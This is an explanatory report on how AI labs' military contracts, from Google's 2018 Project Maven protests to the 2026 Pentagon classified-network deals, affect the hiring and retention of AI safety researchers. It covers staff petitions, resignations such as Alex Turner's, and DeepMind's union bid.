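# Effects of defense work on recruiting and retaining AI safety researchers

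## What is in dispute, and who counts as a safety researcher?

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies supply their models to the US military. They also employ researchers to keep those models from doing harm. Some of these researchers don't want to do military work, or certain kinds of it, and a few have resigned. People disagree about whether these departures are significant and whether military work also attracts people who are good for safety. The answers matter because the companies do much of their safety research themselves, and that research depends on the staff they can hire and keep.

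### Safety researchers and their colleagues

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Its safety researchers are the people whose main job is to study or prevent harmful behavior by AI systems. Some work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. Others work on interpretability, the study of how a trained model produces its answers internally. Others test, preferably before release, whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network. OpenAI has a team called Preparedness that tests for such dangerous capabilities. According to Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*, the company has sought researchers and a "threat modeller" for the team.

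Information-security staff have a different job, which is to keep intruders out of the company's systems and prevent the theft of its models. They would do much the same work at a bank. Their field has long experience to draw on, and RAND, a US research institute, has looked to the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, among others, for lessons that frontier labs could use. However, security-minded staff, meaning people whose background in information security, intelligence, biodefense, nuclear or military work taught them to expect adversaries, sometimes do safety work. Anthropic, for instance, has looked for a specialist to design the rules for how its models respond to questions about chemical weapons and explosives.

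Employees who object to defense work on ethical grounds can hold any job. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, had started there on AI for routing power through electrical grids. The DeepMind staff in Britain who began a bid to unionize over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*) were not mainly safety researchers either. Alex Turner, who describes his departure from DeepMind in an essay for the newsletter Transformer, was a safety researcher who worked on alignment. A headline about "AI researchers" quitting may refer to Turner or to Liguori, but only Turner's departure directly reduces a lab's capacity for safety work.

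Objections also differ in scope. Liguori told Biddle that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people, an objection that no change in contract wording would meet. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees made a narrower demand in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted their employers to refuse two uses, domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. These are the main "red lines" of the dispute, meaning uses that a company or its staff refuse in advance. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who left DeepMind in October, objected to how Google governs its military work. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of BBC interviews, reports his complaint that Google apparently has no right to control or veto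 what the Pentagon does with its AI. A lab could meet the letter's demands and resolve that complaint while still selling to the military.

### From office software to targeting

Defense work means supplying models, cloud services or research to armed forces or intelligence agencies, and much of it is unrelated to weapons. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War by the government since that year) signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the contract documents, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the prototypes ordered ranged from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting".

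The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 covers the same range (Department of War, 2026). GenAI.mil, at the mild end, gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial models for everyday tasks. Over 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The more directly military uses are combat simulation and software agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI was already helping US forces identify potential targets in the war with Iran.

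Helping an officer choose a target differs from running an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets with no human in the process. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that today's large models are too big and too slow to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more about precedent, and about the fact that the same general-purpose model can draft memos and help plan strikes. Staff who have never worked on a military project may therefore have improved a military product.

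Some defense work runs on ordinary networks. Classified deployment means running a model on secret government networks, where the company may see little or nothing of its use, depending on the arrangement. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it will run the model in its own cloud, keep control of the filters and monitors around it, and involve staff with security clearances. Kirsch had the impression that Google knew little about how the Pentagon deploys its models. Secrecy is a particular problem for safety researchers because much of their work is watching what a model does and correcting it, and those without clearances cannot watch it on classified networks.

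"Any lawful use" terms let the government use a model for any purpose it considers legal, even if the company's usage policy, its list of things customers may not do, would normally forbid it. In his January memo, Hegseth asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This matters where the law is permissive. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the same complaint to the Pentagon in July, writing in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) that an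 all-lawful-use standard "leaves the door wide open" to abuses of civil liberties and to civilian harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, raised the opposite worry on a podcast, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and leave the military with a tool that does not work.

Contracts that permit "all lawful purposes" can still differ. OpenAI's adds limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to lawyers who spoke to Nolan, Google's has softer wording on both that the company could not enforce.

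The main events, in order:

- 2018: Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage with AI. Google decides not to renew the contract and publishes its weapons pledge, a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- 4 February 2025: Google removes the weapons pledge.
- July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI sign their Pentagon contracts.
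- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- 26–27 February 2026: Anthropic refuses to give up its two red lines; OpenAI reaches its own agreement a day later.
- April 2026: Google agrees to classified deployment.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies, Anthropic not among them.
- June–October 2026: Turner, then Kirsch and Liguori, leave DeepMind.

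### Four positions

The claim that defense work drives people out has been made since the protests began. In an April 2018 letter, preserved in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), Google staff warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". That warning was about talent in general. The version about safety comes from Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, where he writes that after the deal was signed, "I just couldn't do any more work." He had not taken a job at another AI company when he wrote that, so his departure had not simply moved a researcher from one lab to another.

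The contrary view, that defense work attracts security-minded people who strengthen safety, has fewer outright advocates and must be inferred from what organizations say about their own appointments. OpenAI (2024) said that its choice of Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, as a board member reflected its "commitment to safety and security". In 2026 the company promised that cleared safety and alignment researchers would take part in its Pentagon deployment and help improve the systems over time. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has founded a Frontier Security Institute and given its own new president the task of building ties with the national security community, among others. Hegseth wrote that "the best American talent" would notice the military's faster pace in AI, though he was referring to jobs in the armed services. None of this shows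 that a Pentagon contract ever brought a good safety researcher to a lab. A retired general can join a board for many reasons, and a lab can hire a biodefense expert without selling to the military.

Others would say that all of this is minor beside pay, prestige and the freedom to do interesting research. This is more an inference from how the job market behaves than a position anyone campaigns for. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that top researchers keep moving from lab to lab despite enormous pay, and choose among companies by culture, mission and technical resources. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributes DeepMind's troubles to the causes in its title, none of them military. But "mission" is on Axios' list, and a weapons contract may well change what people think a company's mission is.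 More directly against this view, Meghan Bobrowsky of the Wall Street Journal, whose report Low (2026) reposted, found that values have often mattered more than money to the most sought-after recruits.

For others, whether defense work is acceptable depends on the terms. Amodei writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks, objecting to only two uses. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), would have preferred the company to avoid weapons and spying altogether, but thinks the deal should be judged more by the safeguards and monitoring OpenAI manages to build than by the contract's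 wording.

These are mostly arguments about what a lab ought to do. Bobrowsky's report offers some evidence for the separate claim that the terms also affect hiring. She wrote that Anthropic's refusal gave it an advantage over its rivals in the competition for talent. Anthropic was already doing extensive defense work by then, so this advantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that any military contract repels the people a lab wants. It is easier to explain if those people care about the limits a company sets on such work.

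### Four quantities

People who hold these positions are often answering different questions, so several of them could be right at once. There are at least four such questions: how many safety researchers leave because of defense work, how many decide not to apply because of it, how many join because of it, and how the resulting mix of staff affects the safety work.

Suppose a lab has a hundred safety researchers. Ten leave over a military contract, and ten others join from biodefense and intelligence. Headcount is unchanged, but the team may now be better at spotting a model that could help a terrorist and worse at telling management to delay a launch, or the reverse. Much depends on the lab's safety culture, its shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on hazards even when doing so hinders its other goals. It also matters where the ten who left went. If they joined a rival with stricter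 terms, the lab lost them but safety research as a whole did not. Some might have left that year anyway, since people in this market change labs so often, so the contract's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

Public resignations are the most visible evidence, but they capture only part of the first quantity. The BBC spoke to people who had left DeepMind and to others who were still working out their departure. Liguori told the BBC that in principle she may not criticize Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues fear retaliation and damage to their careers, though Google says it has safe channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. People under these pressures can leave quietly, and outsiders cannot tell them from people who left for better pay. Those who speak out probably have savings, a reputation or unusual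 determination. Public resignations can also overstate the quantity, since someone who was leaving anyway may give the contract as the reason.

Resignations also don't measure how many people object. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity while still working at those companies. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said the open letter against Google's deal had about a thousand signatures by early May. People can't resign over a contract they don't know about, and the same researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the deal.

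Resignations provide no evidence about people who never apply. A doctoral student who reads about the Pentagon agreements and takes a university post instead does not appear in any lab's records. A lab can count applications, but a fall in that number could have many causes, and the mix of applicants could change even if the number stays steady. To study this group, researchers have to ask people which jobs they would refuse, or offer them real choices between employers and observe what they choose.

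## What did the 2018 Project Maven protests do to Google's staff and hiring?

Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, in the best-known staff revolt over military AI. The protests got results within about three months, and management let the contract lapse. Reporters followed the revolt closely, but it is weaker evidence about safety researchers than its fame suggests, because none of the people publicly identified as leaving over Maven was a safety researcher.

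### What Google supplied

In 2017 the Pentagon's drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Maven, gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 to find and label objects in the footage using computer vision software. The first users, special operators in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. Even after it had begun to help them, more than half its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

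Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, wanted DeepMind to build it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that DeepMind never answered Cukor and that he had no more success with Google Brain, Google's other AI research group. By Manson's account, Cukor ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. DeepMind had a reason to keep away, since according to Turner the terms of its 2014 sale to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. So the researchers most like today's safety researchers apparently had no part in the contract.

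In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month subcontract to provide software that detects objects in drone video. Management told staff that this was only open-source code, which the military could have used without Google's help. Critics replied that Google was also lending its engineers. Beyond object detection, Cukor hoped for a "Google Earth for war" on which an officer could click a dot and get coordinates for a strike.

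The Maven contract was small for a company with $110 billion in yearly revenue. One official told employees it was worth $9 million, while an internal email gave a figure of up to $15 million, according to Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a reprint of a New York Times report. But according to another email, Maven was expected to grow to $250 million a year. Some officials also thought it could help Google win the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth billions.

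### From rumor to petition

Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin who helped keep Google's cloud systems running, heard about Maven months before most of her colleagues. In an interview with Internet Health Report (2022), she recalls a meeting in late 2017 at which a technical lead told her that her team would have to work on "air gapped" data centers, cut off from outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. She asked why the company would take on such an expensive project and was told it was for Maven. Colleagues she told could hardly believe it. She raised her objections with almost every senior person she could reach.

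More Google employees learned about Project Maven in late February 2018. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the project at a staff meeting and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Executives called the work "non-offensive" and said it would save lives.

Staff then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Maven and adopt an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (South Asia Citizens Wire, *USA*, 2018). The second request was an objection to all military work of this kind, much broader than the red lines of 2026. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that over 3,100 people had signed by 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. By the start of June the number had passed 4,600, according to a Reuters report carried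 by Firstpost, *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018). More than 700 employees had also joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, where they planned further protests.

### Who resigned, and why

In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. A source told Reuters that the figure was at least 13, and the New York Times wrote of "a handful". A week after the Reuters report, Kelleher (2018) wrote in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that "dozens" were leaving, but none of the earlier reports supports that number. The best estimate for the period before Google backed down is about 13.

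Gizmodo's reporters spoke to several of these people but didn't publish their names or jobs. Some thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that could get someone killed, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others complained that executives had stopped listening. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity were also grievances.

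Thirteen of the 4,600 signers resigned, or about one in 350. If, say, 5 percent of the signers would have left Google in an ordinary year, that would be 230 people, and thirteen more would hardly show in the company's records, even if all thirteen would otherwise have stayed.

Laura Nolan, who worked on software reliability, is the best documented case. She was probably not one of the thirteen, since Girl Geek X dates her departure to June. Meredith Whittaker, who organized much of the protest, did work closer to AI safety. She managed a program in Google's research division and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the ethics of how people use AI. But her departure is hard to attribute to Maven, because she welcomed the end of the contract and stayed another year. By the time she left in July 2019, SiliconANGLE (2019) reported, she had also helped lead a walkout over Google's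 treatment of women and its handling of sexual misconduct. According to Wired, four of that walkout's seven organizers had resigned by then, two of them alleging retaliation.

One of the unnamed dozen may have worked on AI safety. The New York Times reported that many of Google's top AI researchers feared the contract was a first step toward lethal uses of AI, but there is no sign that many of these researchers left.

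### What the protesters won

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google would still complete the nine months left on the contract, so the protesters had stopped a renewal but not the existing work.

Six days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles. Most of the document consists of general aims, among them that Google would build and test its AI for safety. At the end, Google lists four kinds of AI that it will not design or deploy:

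- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where the risk is "material" Google may go ahead if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh it;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help others to do so;
- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or international law, as most countries understand them.

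The second and third items make up the weapons pledge that Google dropped in 2025. The signers had asked for much more. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

It isn't clear that the principles, which Google wrote to calm its staff, would have ruled out Maven. Google had always maintained that the software only flagged images for a person to look at, which makes it hard to call injury its principal purpose. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who co-wrote an academics' letter against the contract, said that governments dispute the international norms cited in the surveillance clause, so whether Google should have rejected Maven under its own rule depends on how one reads it. Laura Nolan thought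 the clause was close to meaningless, because in her view the norms are whatever the United States and its intelligence allies want them to be. She called it her "last straw", and it helped drive her to leave Google.

In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond the government certifications it held. The first reason was an effect of the protest, but the missing certifications would have been an obstacle without it. Google was also unlikely to win, because the Pentagon planned to choose a single supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft had far larger cloud businesses.

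The 2018 protests are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a company refuses its employees' demands. Most of the 4,600 signers got at least part of what they wanted within weeks, which gave them a reason to stay. Nobody knows how many more would have resigned after the first thirteen if Greene had announced that Google would renew the contract.

### Students and recruiters

Google staff had warned in their letter that Maven would hurt the company's ability to compete for talent. Some students tried to make that happen through a pledge to refuse job interviews at Google, started by the Stanford Solidarity Network, a campus activist group. The pledge had 52 signatures on 5 June, according to The Stanford Daily's *Amid drone program controversy, students boycott Google internships* (2018), and Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* later reported more than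 100.

Niloufar Salehi, one of the first students to sign the pledge, was finishing a doctorate in computer science and had been getting emails from a Google recruiter. In Gizmodo's *Students Pledge to Refuse Job Interviews at Google*, she said she doubted that complaining to the recruiter would achieve anything, and that students with such sought-after skills could do more together. Several signers had already interviewed or interned at Google. Other students agreed with the pledge but wouldn't sign because of their immigration status or confidentiality agreements with tech companies, so the number of signatures understates the pledge's support.

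Google might well have wanted to hire the students who signed MoveOn's *Students Pledge to Refrain from Interviewing with Google*. Just over half of the early signers were computer scientists, from universities including Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich. Signers promised to refuse interviews until Google left Maven and committed never to develop military technology. Google didn't meet the second condition, so anyone who kept the promise would have gone on refusing interviews after the Maven contract ended. It is unknown how many did. Students who had no plans to work at Google, or who had better offers, would have given up nothing by signing.

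Google's parent, Alphabet, grew from about 80,000 employees to nearly 99,000 during 2018, so there was no general hiring crisis, and a hundred refusals would have made no visible difference to its growth. These totals don't show whether the most ethically concerned candidates went elsewhere, which is the loss that would matter for safety work.

There is little sign that Google's managers feared the protests would hurt staffing or hiring. The internal emails that the New York Times described were about revenue, and the paper reported that business-minded officials worried about losing Pentagon contracts because of the protests. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google." Companies like Google find many of their recruits through their staff, and an unhappy employee who stays can do the same damage by keeping quiet when a friend asks about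 jobs, though no one has measured how often that happened.

### Maven after Google

Maven continued after Google left. The contract ran out in 2019, but the military kept using Google's algorithms, which a startup called Xnor.ai maintained until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon also supplied algorithms. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company that already had military customers, for the map-like display he had wanted from Google. Every US combatant command now uses the resulting product, Maven Smart System, and US forces have relied on it in the war with Iran.

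Some people in the program think the protest did real harm. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul, arguing that the drones would otherwise have had better AI sooner. Kraus quotes him without endorsing the claim, which would be very hard to check. Cukor did lose the company he had considered the best in the world at this work. But if the protest slowed Maven down, it did so by removing a supplier for a time, and other companies soon filled the gap.

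The hiring change most clearly linked to Maven is one the protesters didn't ask for. Manson told The Wire China that as a result of the affair, technology companies set up separate units for government work and staffed them with military veterans, who were already comfortable with it. Employees who objected could work elsewhere in the company. She gives no numbers and was describing the whole industry. But if she is right, Maven led people with different values to sort into different jobs within companies instead of into different companies. This arrangement lets a company take defense contracts and keep most of its objectors.

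Letting staff opt out of defense projects by choosing their team works better for cloud services than for today's AI. An engineer in 2018 could avoid Maven by staying off the Maven team, but a transfer doesn't help a researcher who works on Gemini, because Google also supplies that general-purpose model to the Pentagon.

Google also made it harder for staff to organize. Laura Nolan told Fortune that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, one of several reasons employees had less leverage by 2026.

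The common claim that the protest worked is true of Google's contracts and, for less than seven years, of its policy. The evidence about its staff consists of about a dozen resignations, a student pledge of unknown effect, and Manson's account of separate government units. Even if Google released figures on who left in the following year, they would not settle the question, because no one could separate Maven's effect on departures from that of the walkout over sexual misconduct. The walkout drew some 20,000 people and, according to Kowitt (2019) in *Inside Google's Civil War*, started in Tokyo on 1 November 2018.

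### The autonomous weapons pledge

Six weeks after Google published its principles, many leading AI researchers pledged not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" anyone else in doing so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. Some 2,400 individuals and over 160 organizations had signed by that day, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018).

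DeepMind signed the pledge as an organization. Its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed, as did Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, according to Common Dreams (2018). Anca Dragan, who later joined DeepMind to lead its work on safety and alignment, signed too. None of the known Maven resignations were by safety researchers, but some of the people who now lead or employ them took a public position that summer.

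The pledge covers only weapons that kill without a human making the final decision. Conn expressly excludes the drones then in use, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons, so an engineer could have written code for Maven and kept the pledge.

It went further than Google's weapons pledge in another respect, because its signers, including Hassabis and Dean, committed themselves personally. Their commitment still stood after Google withdrew its own in 2025 by changing a web page.

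Turner relied on this when he tried to stop Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Over lunch he urged Dean to threaten to resign if Google handed over its models without binding limits, which he believed the pledge required. He is "comfortable guessing" that Dean made no such threat. Turner thinks a signer in Dean's position has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why he no longer holds it, or quit.

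Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) does not mention resigning, however. It was written with weapons makers in mind, before any company was selling the military a general-purpose model. Dean could argue that supplying such a model does not support autonomous weapons until someone uses it to build one. Turner would answer that a company already supports them when it gives up its say over how the military uses a model. The pledge does not define "support" in a way that would settle this disagreement.

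## How did Google's staff respond after it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025?

Google removed its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, but the largest protests came more than a year later, when it agreed to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks. Four employees have since resigned and said publicly that Google's military work was the reason. Only one of them, Alex Turner, was a safety researcher.

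### What Google took out of its principles

Google's 2018 AI Principles ended with a list of four kinds of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the whole list from its website in the first days of February 2025. Bloomberg noticed first, according to a news report that a blogger copied into *I know "don't be evil" is from another era of Google*. The new text has no list of excluded uses, and Hive Security, a computer security website, describes it as broader governance language. In it, Google commits to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

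Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the change in a post. They argued that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

Since Google dropped the pledge, employees who object to a weapons contract can no longer point to a sentence that forbids it. They have to argue that the contract's harms outweigh its benefits, usually against managers who know more about both.

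Hassabis has since told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, replies that this cannot be true because the document has lost its prohibitions. He argues that principles exist to bind people before they are tempted to make exceptions. Hassabis's claim is partly defensible, since the 2018 document did not rule out all military work and allowed some risky technologies if their benefits were large enough. But it prohibited weapons and norm-breaking surveillance regardless of the benefits, whereas since 2025 Google has weighed the benefits and risks of those uses too.

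Nothing like the Maven petition followed in 2025, not even in July, when Google signed its Pentagon contract.

### Earlier discontent at DeepMind

In 2024, while the pledge was still in force, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organizations, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024). The pledge, made in 2018, had never forbidden such contracts, so restoring it would not have met the signers' demand.

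In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that around 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google dropping the pledge and to its dealings with the Israeli military. The newspaper also reported that at least five DeepMind employees had resigned over these issues in the preceding two months. None of the five has been publicly identified as a safety researcher. Their resignations are also poor evidence of the effect of dropping the pledge, because people who were angry about the dealings with the Israeli military might have left even if Google had kept it.

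### The petition to Jeff Dean

Managers told DeepMind staff at a meeting in January 2026 that more Pentagon agreements were coming, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). By March, Google had agreed to supply the military with AI agents for unclassified work.

In January, officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and began a campaign to end those sales. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for "any lawful use" terms, he took up that issue as well.

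On 26 February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over its red lines, Turner posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel urging Google to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. Turner understood that Google discouraged organizing in its large channels, so he noted who had responded and wrote to them privately about a petition. About 250 people from DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two.

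Turner addressed the petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. He had concluded that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, because each AI team depends on a few people who are hard to replace. Dean was perhaps the hardest to replace. He had also publicly criticized the immigration authorities and signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. In the petition, Turner copied Anthropic's red lines, which protect only Americans from mass surveillance, and he later regretted asking for so little.

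Dean took a public stand in March by signing the court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind. The New York Times reported later that month that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. A former official told the paper that the signatures on the brief had added to those worries. For a few weeks, then, Google's staff had some influence on the negotiations without anyone resigning, because the Pentagon feared that the company might back out again.

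Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use" terms. He circulated a memo arguing that it would, because it had complied with the government in smaller matters and had large government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about. Google later accepted such terms, though Turner doesn't think he persuaded any of the managers.

### The letter to Sundar Pichai

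In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. About twenty were senior, up to the rank of vice president. Organizers told Bloomberg that hundreds of the signers were AI researchers (*Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). However, AI research includes far more than safety research.

The signers mainly feared autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they asked Google to refuse every classified contract. They reasoned that such uses could occur on a secret network without their knowing or being able to stop them. They also wanted Google to disclose its current defense contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. Turner signed although he did not think refusing every classified contract was the right line to draw, only that it was better than no line. The number of signatures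 therefore overstates how many people held the letter's position.

According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the signers warned of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world". This 2026 sentence doesn't mention talent, whereas an almost identical warning in the Maven letter was about Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

The letter drew less support than the 2018 Maven petition. By early May it had about a thousand signatures, fewer than a quarter of the Maven petition's 4,600, even though the company had nearly doubled in size. That may partly be because Google acted so fast. The Maven petition circulated for about three months before Google gave way, whereas news of the 2026 agreement came within hours of the letter.

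### The terms of the agreement

Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Information, a technology news site, reported the agreement on 28 April. Turner learned of it shortly before midnight from a Signal group chat, and he writes that Google never announced it internally.

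The clause on the two red lines, as quoted by PYMNTS, describes the system as "not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, and adds that it "should not be used" for them "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" is closer to a wish. It is also unclear whether the words about oversight apply to both uses. If they do, the clause allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervises it. The clause doesn't specify who decides what is "appropriate".

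Another provision, quoted in a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Safety teams often spend their time building and testing such settings, which include filters that make a model decline certain requests.

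Reuters could not verify The Information's report, but other sources support parts of it. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios. According to Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'*, a Google spokesperson repeated the wording about what the system is "not intended for" and said the company supports government agencies on both classified and unclassified projects. Google's public-sector division described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract.

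Google reportedly withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, and Turner takes this as a sign that its ethics review can sometimes stop a project. He doubts that the review can do much under the new agreement. Reviewers can reject a drone contract because its purpose is clear from the start, but under "any lawful use" terms Google approves the arrangement once, and nobody has to consult the reviewers again when an officer uses Gemini for something new. It is hard to see how Google could then apply its own test of whether benefits outweigh risks.

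### The request for union recognition

On 5 May DeepMind workers in Britain asked Google to recognize the CWU and a second union, Unite. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people attached to the London office. The workers gave management ten working days to agree or to accept mediated talks before starting a legal process to compel recognition.

The CWU said that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid. Google responded that "there has been no vote to unionize". As Nolan makes clear, both statements can be true, because the union had asked only its own members, not all of DeepMind's staff. People who have joined a union in a dispute over military contracts are very likely to support its bid. Without the number who voted, readers can infer almost nothing from the 98 percent about opinion among the thousand.

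The workers wanted an end to all use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also asked for an independent ethics body, the return of the weapons pledge, and the right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. That right would do little for the people who build Gemini, because Google supplies it to both military and civilian customers. The campaign's organizers seem to have understood this, since the CWU said their plans included "research strikes" in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

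One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff have never had direct leverage and could only make a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. Current and former employees said even this had become harder since 2018 because layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining position.

### Alex Turner's proposal and resignation

Turner published his account on 15 July 2026, after leaving DeepMind. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies him as an AI safety researcher, and Turner calls himself one of hundreds of research scientists at the company. He spent the weeks before the agreement trying to change its terms.

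Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for. If Dean threatened to leave and Pichai asked what would keep him, answering "don't sign a bad deal" would probably lead to a contract that only looked better. So Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, which he later published as *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts*.

The first part was contract language that would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control, as well as untargeted profiling, which means using AI to draw conclusions about people not under any particular suspicion. Turner worried more about profiling than about surveillance itself, since the government already holds much of the data. The language allowed uses such as missile defense and provided for audits that respected military secrecy. Turner expected Google's cloud division to push contracts through any loophole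 and the Pentagon to resist having terms at all, so he tried to make the wording hold up against both.

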